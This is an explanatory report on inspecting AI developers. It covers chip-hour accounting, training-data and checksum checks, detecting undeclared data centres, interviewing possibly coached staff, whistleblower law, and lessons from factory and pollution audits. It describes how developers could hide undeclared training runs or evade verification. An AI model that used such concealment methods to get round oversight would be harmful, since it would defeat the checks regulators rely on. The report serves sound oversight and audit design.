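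Suppose the initial training is recorded as taking a million steps and 42 million chip-hours, or 42 chip-hours a step. The inspectors repeat 20 steps on 1,000 chips, which should take about 50 minutes at that rate, and find that each step needs only 35 chip-hours. Over a million steps, the difference comes to 7 million chip-hours, just enough for an undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations.

There are innocent explanations for this too. A job spread over 20,000 chips wastes more time on communication than one on 1,000, and the original run may have crashed and repeated some steps. The developer should have records of any crashes. Repeating all the steps between two checkpoints takes longer. If the checkpoints were 500 steps apart, it would need 21,000 chip-hours, or most of a day on 1,000 chips.

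Scher and Thiergart want such checks to happen in a data centre that both sides trust, and call this "a tall order". If inspectors used the developer's own chips, they would have to trust those chips to report correctly. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to escape detection when only part of a training run is repeated.

Both papers mostly consider governments that suspect each other and can use intelligence agencies to cheat. A private company has fewer resources. Its suppliers keep their own records, a court can order it to produce documents, and its engineers can resign and talk. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that it will probably be possible to evade their chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done.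 For a first inspection of a company, ordinary accounting seems a better choice than new hardware. Ansari reports an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### When the declared run is the problem

Chip accounting can't show that a declared run was safe. The training errors that Anthropic and Google have disclosed happened in ordinary runs, and their chip-hours would presumably have added up. Inspectors need a model's training data, reward settings and test results to examine how it learned.

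Inspectors can't read all of the training data because there is far too much of it, but they can search it. Suppose a developer says it removed papers on how to make viruses more dangerous. Inspectors could draw 100 such papers at random from a specialist's list and search the data for them. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the papers on the list are still in the data. Paraphrases and translations could remain, so inspectors should search for distinctive ideas as well as exact text.

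Reward settings are harder to judge. The code that scores a model's answers may have changed dozens of times during the run, and inspectors need the version that applied at each stage. They could ask for the history of changes and compare it with the developer's written rules, starting with any it has published. If the developer promises not to reward models for what they write in their reasoning, inspectors can check whether the scoring code had access to that text. This work takes a specialist, who could probably check only a few of the settings in one or two days.

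Test results should come from the same version of the model that the company releases. A company might test a checkpoint on 1 March, train the model for another two weeks and release it on 20 March with the old results. Inspectors can compare the checksums of the tested checkpoint and the released model. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the checksums differ, the company has to explain what changed.

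Inspectors can also use chip-hours to check claims about safety testing, because testing a model takes computing. If a safety report describes 5,000 long tasks, and similar tasks normally use about two chip-hours each, inspectors should find records of roughly 10,000 chip-hours. If they find only 600, the company may have run only about 300 tasks, or it may have run the rest through its ordinary serving system, where the requests should still be on record. This is the reverse of the delivery-note calculation, because inspectors are looking for work that the company claims to have done but apparently didn't.

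### Undeclared data centres

These checks assume that the inspectors know about all the chips. Another 10,000 chips elsewhere would provide 21.6 million chip-hours over the same 90 days, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and none of those chip-hours would appear in the declared data centre's accounts.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer could spread a training run over several modest sites that wouldn't stand out. Inspectors could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

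Inspectors could ask the chip maker for a list of every chip it has delivered to the company and look for the serial numbers in the racks. If they pick 300 of the 50,000 chips at random and find every one, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missing. But 1% is 500 chips, which could still supply about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

Delivery records don't show rented chips, so inspectors also need the developer's payment records. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. A developer that spends billions on computing could easily overlook that amount in a summary, but its ledger should still show who received it. Inspectors should include payments by subsidiaries and ask about chips that partners provide free or in exchange for shares. If they have the legal power to demand information, they could also ask the main cloud companies whether the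 developer is a customer.

Power data are a rough guide to where large numbers of chips might be. With cooling, 10,000 chips would use around 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. Smaller projects are much harder to spot. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts, which is not unusual for a large office building. Electricity use alone also isn't enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such methods raise false alarms.

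Satellite images can show new substations and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show heat. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. The images would be most useful for checking whether a developer's list of sites omits a large data centre that it is known to have built or leased. If the developer rented 5,000 chips in a building full of other companies' machines, the landlord's invoice would show this but satellite images would not.

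## Interviewing staff who may have been coached

Inspectors can ask an engineer why 1,000 chips ran an unlabelled job for a month, which is quicker than working it out from power readings. She may also know about practices that nobody recorded. But the company may have told her what to say, and she may have her own reasons to keep quiet.

### How factories coach workers

In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors from 16 countries, cited by Transparentem, 40% reported meeting workers who seemed to be giving rehearsed answers. The survey could not capture workers who rehearsed well enough to convince the auditor.

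Transparentem's own evidence comes from interviews with hundreds of workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar since 2016, mostly conducted one at a time and at length. Its findings about audits at nearly 20 factories and mills come from a fraction of these interviews, because investigators didn't ask everybody about audits. Some workers had not seen the deception their colleagues described. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how coaching works, but they don't show how common it is.

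Some of the coaching was very specific. A worker in India, hired at 15, said staff made her and others memorize false dates of birth. At a factory in Myanmar, staff told workers to say they had Sundays off. One worker there said the factory handed out written answers to auditors' questions and hid the sheets before each audit. At a factory in Malaysia, managers had Indonesian workers sign a statement that the company had repaid their recruitment fees, which it had not yet done. About a year later, the day before an audit, managers called a meeting to rehearse the same claim.

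Managers also influenced who spoke to auditors and who could hear them. A worker at one factory in Myanmar said staff chose the interviewees and promised them pocket money. At another, staff reportedly stood close enough to listen. A few workers described payments of 10,000 to 30,000 kyat, two to six times the daily minimum wage, for good answers.

Some of the pressure came before the job started. Recruiters in Bangladesh filmed workers bound for two Malaysian factories saying they had paid no fees. One man had already paid about $2,100. Another said the recruiters threatened to cancel the flight of anyone who refused to lie.

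Workers may also lie without any threat from a manager. Several told Transparentem that if the factory failed an audit, it would lose its orders and they would lose their jobs. One worker in Myanmar thought buyers would withdraw even the orders that workers were still sewing.

### Why surprise does little against coaching

If the auditors in Malaysia had arrived unannounced, managers could not have held their rehearsal the day before. But the workers had signed the false statement a year earlier and would probably have remembered what it said. A surprise visit doesn't stop a worker from giving a false date of birth she has memorized, or make her less afraid of losing her job.

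Surprise may be more useful for finding evidence of coaching. The factory in Myanmar had to hide its answer sheets before an audit, so an auditor who arrived without warning might have found one. An AI developer's equivalent might be a page on its internal website about what to say to inspectors. Some of its advice could be proper, such as not to guess or discuss customers' data, but instructions to deny that a model exists would be a serious finding.

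### Ways to get truer answers

Interviews away from the factory can produce different answers. After a buyer's assessor found no deception over the guarded passport lockers in Malaysia, Transparentem spoke to workers again, and several still said they couldn't get their passports freely. It isn't clear where the assessor held its interviews, so location may not explain the difference. People who agree to meet an investigator in their free time may also have more complaints than their colleagues.

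Interviewing workers with managers nearby is risky. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights* describes two reports on a Russell Athletic factory in Honduras. One, by an expert with ties to the International Labour Organization, confirmed that the company had violated workers' right to organize and noted that managers were often close by during interviews. The Fair Labor Association accepted the other report, which dismissed the allegations.

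An inspector can avoid handpicked interviewees by drawing names from the payroll, but this misses anyone managers have left off it. The Outlaw Ocean cites a study which found that factory managers in China can omit minority workers, such as North Koreans, from the records they hand over. Inspectors should therefore also approach people they meet on site, and they need to speak the workers' language. When a clothing company used two audits to argue that a factory in Dandong had no forced labour, a US judge rejected the audits partly because the auditor spoke no Korean and couldn't have interviewed North Korean workers.

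More time probably helps. Transparentem describes two audits of the same site, which had between 1,500 and 2,000 workers:

| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Workers interviewed | 135 | 210 |
| Time spent on interviews | 4 hours | 2½ days |
| Average length | Not stated | 30 minutes alone, 45 minutes in groups |
| Result | No major problems that needed immediate correction | Several major problems |

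The first team would have needed 17 interviewers working without a break to give 135 people half an hour each in four hours, so its interviews were probably much shorter or held in large groups. But the teams were different, and the second may simply have been better.

Worker organisations can report things that auditors overlook or leave out. In 805 Fair Labor Association audits between 2002 and 2010, only 5% of the violations that auditors found concerned workers' freedom to organise, compared with a third of the allegations made by workers or their representatives. The gap exaggerates what auditors missed, because unions tend to complain about attacks on unions, and auditors' totals include many minor safety problems. But it suggests that audit interviews weren't bringing up one of workers' main concerns. Few AI researchers seem to belong to a union, so inspectors would have to rely more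 on other channels.

An anonymous hotline lets people choose when to talk, without colleagues seeing them walk into an interview room. The allegations in the Fair Labor Association's files are the closest thing to evidence for hotlines here, because they also came from outside the audits. They don't show how many tips are accurate or how many workers never call. An inspector who gets a one-line tip also needs a way to ask the caller questions.

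Repeated contact helps with that, and it can both produce accusations and correct them. When Transparentem went back to the Indonesian workers who had signed the false statement, they said the factory had since paid them, and the factory confirmed it. Transparentem recommends interviewing workers several times and giving them a way to reach the auditor afterwards. It also wants auditors to assure workers that their testimony won't cause the factory to lose orders. An auditor can't honestly promise this unless the buyer has agreed first.

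### What staff at AI developers could lose

An AI researcher who loses her job can usually find another well-paid one, so a threat of dismissal should frighten her less than it would a migrant worker in debt. This may not be true if her visa depends on her employer. In the United States, a worker on a common type of skilled-worker visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave.

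Shares can give the company more leverage than salaries do. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Staff of a private company often can't sell their shares until the company organizes a sale, so a manager can hurt them financially without dismissing them.

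Employees' shares could also have much the same effect as a factory's orders. If an inspector's finding delayed a release, the shares of everyone at the company might lose value, so an engineer could say less to protect herself and her friends, without anyone coaching her. But an engineer who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign and talk.

Many staff have also signed confidentiality terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns except to the companies. Six of the 13 remained anonymous, according to The Hill. Such terms can silence people even when a court wouldn't enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March GAO report, which found that employees often don't know which terms are unenforceable. US securities regulators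 penalize companies for imposing agreements that impede reporting to the regulators, whether or not the agreements silence anyone. One such case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty.

Staff may want a lawyer in the room, but a company lawyer represents the company and could inhibit an engineer as much as a listening manager inhibits a factory worker. The engineer's own lawyer could help her speak by explaining what her contract allows. Inspectors could offer every interviewee the choice of having their own lawyer or no lawyer, and record any case in which the company insisted on having its lawyer present.

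Company computers are not a safe way for staff to talk to inspectors. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes. An engineer who wanted to contact an inspector would be safer using her own phone at home.

The biggest practical difficulty may be that most staff don't know what inspectors are trying to find out. Suppose five people in a department of 200 know that colleagues used a model before its tests were finished. If inspectors interview 12 people at random, they have a 27% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If each of the five would tell the truth only half the time, the chance of hearing about it falls to 14%. Inspectors who start with the people whose accounts used the model earliest will probably find one of the five in a few interviews.

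On balance, these differences probably make AI staff more willing than factory workers to speak, but mostly after they have left or through a channel that hides their names. Inspectors could ask for a list of everyone who left the relevant teams in the past year. Former staff no longer risk dismissal, though they may still hold shares and be bound by confidentiality terms.

### Speaking in public about AI policy

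On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement about the speed of AI development. A copy of the list of signatories that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made that day had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Most gave their names. This was apparently the first time so many people at rival companies had signed such a statement, and it shows that many AI staff will discuss the dangers of their work in public.

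Signing the statement is much weaker evidence that staff would report misconduct. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the statement asks the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, and doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, and both companies endorsed its message. An employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her bosses, and didn't have to reveal anything confidential or accuse a colleague.

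Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have wanted to avoid harassment by strangers rather than trouble at work, but people who won't put their names to a statement their employer supports are unlikely to accuse that employer by name.

Another letter came closer to dissent. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how nearly a thousand people urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Signing it took more courage, but the dispute was already public. The insiders who told reporters about the incidents at Meta and OpenAI are better evidence that some staff will disclose problems, but the reports didn't name them, and they spoke to journalists rather than to an inspector.

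### Legal protection as of December 2026

The law already protects some reports by AI staff, but it depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's rules for developers | In force since January 2026 |
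| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California generally | Violations of any law or regulation | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers with contracts under EU law | Violations of the AI Act | Covers these reports since 2 August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law; some substantial and specific dangers | Apparently not yet law |

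*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law lets a covered employee report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with the power to act. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

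Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law's definition of a covered employee excludes contractors, outside auditors and company staff whose work doesn't directly address the risks the law covers. An infrastructure engineer who noticed an untested model in use might well be in the last group. Section 1102.5 would still protect her reports to the government or within the company, but the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that this section doesn't cover a serious danger that breaks no law.

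SB 53 narrows that gap by penalizing large developers for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework firmly commits the developer to tests before internal use, skipping them is a violation, and the engineer can report it under section 1102.5. If it calls for tests "as appropriate", she may not know whether the law protects her until a court decides.

In Europe, staff can write to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, attach documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Contractors and others who work with a developer professionally can use it too. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of legal protection against retaliation. But AIWI, a non-profit that advises AI whistleblowers, notes that this protection covers people whose contracts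 are under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool but would have to rely mainly on its anonymity for protection.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed either version by 20 August, and neither appears to have become law by early December. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a separate proposal in October that would cover staff at any company under the FTC's jurisdiction.

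Grassley's bill would protect whistleblowers who report some dangers that break no law, forbid companies to enforce confidentiality terms against them, and entitle those who suffer retaliation to twice their back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. The bill covers reports of a danger only if the company failed to respond appropriately, a phrase companies could dispute for years. It doesn't cover violations of state laws such as SB 53, and it doesn't mention visas. It is also unclear whether back pay would include shares an employee had not yet fully earned. The bill also leaves out researchers at independent evaluation organisations, who may be the first outsiders to see a problem.

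None of these laws clearly protects an employee for answering questions from a private evaluator such as METR. Employees would be better protected when talking to government inspectors. Section 1102.5, for example, also covers information that employees give to a public body conducting an investigation, if they reasonably believe it reveals a violation. Private evaluators could partly make up for the weaker protection by getting the developer to promise in writing that staff may answer any question, that confidentiality terms don't apply to the answers, and that nobody will lose shares over them. They should get this promise before they arrive, and the developer should send it to all staff.

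### Interviewing staff about one claim

Suppose a developer says that it never uses a model internally before safety testing. Two inspectors arrive unannounced with working accounts. The company's file on its newest model says that testing finished on Friday 11 September and that staff got access the following Monday. (The case is invented.)

The inspectors first save the usage log and permission history, then use them to choose whom to interview. They don't tell anyone which claim they are checking.

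| Interviewee | Opening question | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer whose account was among the first to use the model | What did you first use it for? | Usage log; the code she was working on |
| A safety tester | When did you get the model, and what did you test first? | Raw test results |
| The engineer who controls access | Who asked you to let people in? | Permission history |
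| The manager who approved internal use | What had you read when you approved it? | Approval file; messages |
| A researcher who has left the team | Which models was the team using in early September? | All of the above |

These questions resemble a technique that Transparentem recommends for checking a worker's age. The auditor asks the worker what grade she reached at school or how old her siblings are, because she may have memorized a false date of birth without adjusting her other answers to match. Similarly, an engineer may have learned to say "we always test first" but not have prepared a false account of what she did in the first week of September.

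The inspectors interview each person alone, with as little time between interviews as possible. Two inspectors interviewing separately can finish five 20-minute interviews in about an hour, which leaves little time for the first interviewees to tell the others what to expect. Each person answers from memory before seeing any records, because someone who has just read a log may adjust their account to fit it.

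The first engineer remembers using the model to fix a bug in the week before Labor Day, which was 7 September. The log shows her first request on 2 September. The tester says he received the model on the 4th, the date of his earliest results. The engineer who controls access recalls letting in about 40 people early "for feedback", and the permission history shows 38. The former researcher remembers the model's codename but isn't sure of the month. The manager says nobody used it before the 14th, which matches his approval file.

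The manager wrote the file, so its agreement with his account adds little. The first engineer's account is stronger evidence because it matches a log that she didn't write. Her account and the permission history together suggest that 38 people had access to the model before testing was complete, and that at least one of them used it before testing began.

The inspectors still have to consider innocent explanations. The engineer might have used an earlier version of the model on 2 September, one that had already passed its tests. The inspectors can check this by comparing checksums. The 38 people might have been part of the testing, but an engineer fixing an ordinary bug presumably was not. The manager may be honestly mistaken, because somebody else could have opened access without telling him. The inspectors should show him the log and write down his explanation before they accuse him of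 lying.

If all five had instead said in almost the same words that testing came first, that alone wouldn't prove coaching, because they might have taken the same training course. The inspectors would ask each of them for a detail that the course couldn't have covered, such as which test took the longest, and check the answer against the test results.

The inspectors also have to protect the engineer who told them about the bug. If they interviewed only five people and then asked the manager about 2 September, he could easily guess who had talked. They could interview another ten people whose answers they don't need, and cite only the log when they question the manager. The log and the permission history are enough to support the finding, so the inspectors can leave the engineer out of their report.

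## Judging what a clean inspection shows

If all five interviewees and the logs had supported the company's claim, the inspectors would have reported that they found nothing wrong, and readers would have had to decide how much safer to consider the company. Two disasters in the garment industry show the danger of concluding too much.

### Certified three weeks before a fire

Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi, received a certificate under the SA8000 labour standard on 20 August 2012 and burned on 11 September. According to the *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, the Italian firm RINA issued the certificate without ever visiting the factory. RINA had subcontracted the audits to a company called RI&CA, which carried them out in June and July. SAAS, the body that accredits SA8000 certifiers, had not accredited RI&CA, which had a reputation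 for approving an unusually high share of Pakistani factories.

SA8000 requires a safe workplace, so fire safety was part of the auditors' job. An official inquiry after the fire found that the building had no fire alarms, its windows had grids on them, and two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. The building also had an illegally built wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

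RINA replied that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit, and that photographs taken after the fire showed very different conditions. That could be true of some of the hazards. A manager can unlock a door in a minute, and a man who had worked there for five years told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days auditors came. Survivors also said they'd had to lie to auditors or lose their jobs. But a factory can't easily take down a mezzanine for the day. Unless somebody built it in the few weeks before the fire, the auditors either failed to see that it was dangerous or left it out of their report.

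Other auditors had also approved the factory. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* reproduces a statement by KiK, a German retailer that bought clothes from Ali Enterprises. KiK said that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, by which time no fire safety findings were left. The factory's managers may have fixed the problems between audits or learned what the auditors looked for.

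### A building that nobody was asked to check

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh with five garment factories inside, collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had assessed two of the factories under the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a standard run by a business association. Human Rights Watch's *Decade After Rana Plaza, Safety Flaws Persist* (2023) reports that the auditors explained that they don't assess building safety and that BSCI auditors lack the expertise to do so. Bureau Veritas had audited a factory in the building for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. According to a Canadian court record reported by BTW Media, Loblaw had not expressly asked the firm to assess the structure, and the firm's auditors were not structural engineers.

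If so, the auditors did not miss the structural defects through carelessness, and their reports should not have changed anyone's opinion of the building. But *More for show than safety*, by the human rights law group ECCHR, points out that one report, by the German firm TÜV Rheinland, described the construction quality as good. That report's readers would have been better off if it had not mentioned construction quality.

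Some of the alleged failures involved things the auditors were supposed to check. Human Rights Watch (2018) describes a complaint that TÜV's audit of Phantom Apparel, one of the five factories, missed child labour and violations of workers' freedom of association.

After the collapse, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord, a binding agreement under which inspectors check factories specifically for fire, electrical and structural dangers. The Accord publishes every inspection report and the progress of repairs. By contrast, when labour groups asked to see the Ali Enterprises audit reports, the organizations behind the certificate cited confidentiality.

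Both cases are famous because people died, and most factories that pass an audit don't burn down or collapse within a year. The cases show that a clean report can be badly wrong, but not how often one is.

### How far a clean visit should change a belief

Under Bayes' rule, how much a clean inspection should lower suspicion of a company depends on two numbers: the chance, estimated before the visit, that the company had a serious hidden practice (the prior), and the chance that the visit would have detected such a practice if it existed.

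Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies are hiding something serious, so the prior is 30%. Inspectors visit all 1,000, and at each of the 300 they have a 22% chance of finding what it is hiding, as in the earlier invented example of a surprise visit.

1. They catch 66 of the 300 and miss the other 234.
2. The 700 companies with nothing to hide also get clean reports, if there are no false alarms.
3. That makes 934 clean reports, of which 234 are wrong.

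The chance that a company with a clean report is hiding something is therefore 234 ÷ 934, or 25%. The visit has lowered it by only five percentage points. If the detection probability were 80%, 60 of the 760 clean reports, or about 8%, would be wrong.

With a prior of *p* and a detection probability of *d*, the chance after a clean visit is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Detection probability | Prior of 10% | Prior of 30% | Prior of 60% |
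|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 22% | 8% | 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2% | 7% |

Rana Plaza fits the first row if the question is whether the building was sound. A detection probability always applies to a particular practice, because a visit that checks one practice thoroughly can be useless for detecting another. Sexual harassment seems to be close to the first row. Human Rights Watch cites figures from ELEVATE, a large auditing firm. In ELEVATE's survey of workers in India, 28% reported experiencing sexual harassment, but only 0.8% of its audits there had detected inhumane treatment of any kind. A percentage of workers isn't comparable with a percentage of audits, but a factory with hundreds of workers would normally have at least one victim, so the audits must have missed nearly all of the harassment.

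Repeated visits can make up for a low detection probability if they are independent, but that is unlikely when the same inspectors use the same methods. If each visit has an independent 22% chance of detection, seven clean visits would lower a 30% prior that a company is hiding something to 7%. Suppose instead that half the companies with something to hide do it too well for these inspectors ever to catch, and that each visit has a 44% chance of catching the other half. The average is still 22%, but seven clean visits lower the probability only to 18%, and further visits will barely reduce it. KiK's four audits may have had this problem.

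### Gujarat changes who pays the auditor

Outsiders can rarely measure how much auditors miss. They could in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must have an auditor measure their emissions in three seasons of each year. Normally the plant chooses the auditor and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half of them under the usual system as a control group, and changed four things for the rest:

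- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants in the control group paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
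- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To measure honesty under the usual system, the colleges also back-checked some control plants near the end, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings, which suggests that the auditors had invented many of theirs. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

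The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms.

Dishonest reporting was evidently a bigger problem than plants staging good results for the auditor, and the reform dealt with it without making the audits a surprise. Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their filters that day and switched them off before the back-check, which would make an accurate audit report look false. But most of the gap between audits and back-checks disappeared under the new system, even though plants there had the same opportunity.

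About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of these readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

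The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, and the number of plants within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. It did use those penalties, and about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. Honest reports about an AI developer might change its behaviour much less if no one could impose a comparable penalty.

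The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began earning pay for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. Back-checks alone might have done little, because a plant could still have hired the most lenient auditor it could find.

The results also make it possible to work out what a passing grade was worth, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant plant as over the limit:

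| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly over the limit | 44% | 39% |
| Of these, share the auditor reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a passing reading was false | 34% | 8% |

Under the usual audit system, the chance of a violation was 44% before the result was known and 34% after a pass, a drop that hardly justified the cost of the audit. Under the new system, a pass lowered the chance from 39% to 8%.

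### Independent auditors can still cut corners

Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please the plants, but an auditor without one may still do a hurried job. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, distinguishes shilling, or covering up for the inspected company, from shirking, or saving effort. Independence reduces shilling but can encourage shirking, because nobody is watching the auditor closely.

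Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel studied 11,099 factory audits done for a large retailer between 2007 and 2017. The retailer's own employees did 28% of them and outside firms did the rest. In audits of similar factories, the retailer's employees recorded 57% more new violations, an average of 6.5 per audit compared with 4.3. In the same analysis, unannounced audits recorded about one more violation than announced ones, less than half the difference between the retailer's employees and outside firms.

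Outside firms also did better when they had competition. They recorded 21% more new violations once the retailer started using its own auditors in the same country, perhaps because the retailer could now check their work or replace them. Audits found about 20% more when a different firm had done the previous one, and firms that had never audited the factory before found the most.

This evidence comes from one retailer, which didn't assign auditors at random, though Palmarozzo matched the audits on earlier results and other characteristics. The retailer also seems to have wanted to know what its suppliers were doing. In-house auditors at a company that would prefer not to know could be worse than outsiders. An AI developer's own safety staff differ from the retailer's auditors because they inspect their own employer. Inspectors employed by an insurer or a major customer would be a closer equivalent,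 since their employer would suffer if the developer had an accident.

Pressure on auditors can also keep problems they found out of their reports. Several auditors told Human Rights Watch about pressure from their own firms. One, who worked in Myanmar, submitted a report with more than 20 findings and got it back with nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another found that a factory in Thailand was giving workers pregnancy tests, and the lead auditor told him to put this in an email and keep it out of the report. A third estimated that clients had retaliated against his firm for accurate reporting in about 20% of the cases he had worked on.

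*Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025), by the advocacy group Partners for Dignity & Rights, makes a more extreme allegation, that the auditing firm Intertek wrote up one audit in three different ways to suit its client. The allegation concerns a factory whose workers' case was before the British courts in 2025.

Inspectors can also miss things because it is late. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analyzed thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations as the day went on. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* puts the drop at 3.2% with each successive inspection and 5.1% when a visit might make the inspector finish late. These effects are small compared with those in Gujarat, but they affect honest inspectors. Jaiswal and Venkatesh (2020), in *Dynamics of Social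 Auditing in the Global Textile and Apparel Supply Chain*, list time pressure, social ties and control by management among the factors that researchers often report as reducing audit quality.

### Evaluators of AI developers

Very few people can inspect an AI developer competently, and METR took part in both of the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe. This makes some of the remedies used in factories hard to apply. Developers can't easily rotate evaluators if only two or three organizations have the skills, and an organization that inspects every developer will miss the same kinds of problems at each one. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation for AI auditors and a non-profit body to audit the auditors, and they warn against growing the field so fast that quality suffers.

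Evaluators depend on developers even when they take no fee. They need access for their next project, and some may want a job at a developer later. METR's investigators have admitted that worry about discouraging other developers influenced how they drafted their report on OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Developers could also pay into a common fund that a separate body would use to hire and assign evaluators, as in Gujarat. Assignment could be only partly random, because there are so few evaluation organizations and an expert on biological weapons may know little about monitoring agents.

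Back-checks seem easier to copy. There are too few developers to re-inspect a random sample of companies, but each inspection consists of many smaller checks. If the first team makes 40, such as counting unmonitored sessions or reading dismissed alerts, a second team could repeat eight of them, chosen at random, a week or two later. The first team would not know which eight, so it would have a reason to do all 40 properly. The developer would have to preserve the original records, because its systems will have changed by then.

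A developer with control over publication can make a critical inspection look clean. Suppose a visit has an 80% chance of finding a serious practice if it exists, but the developer gets half of such findings removed. People outside the company then have a 40% chance of learning about the practice. If they initially thought it 30% likely that the practice existed, a clean public report should lower their estimate to about 20%, instead of the 8% that would be justified if no findings were removed. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

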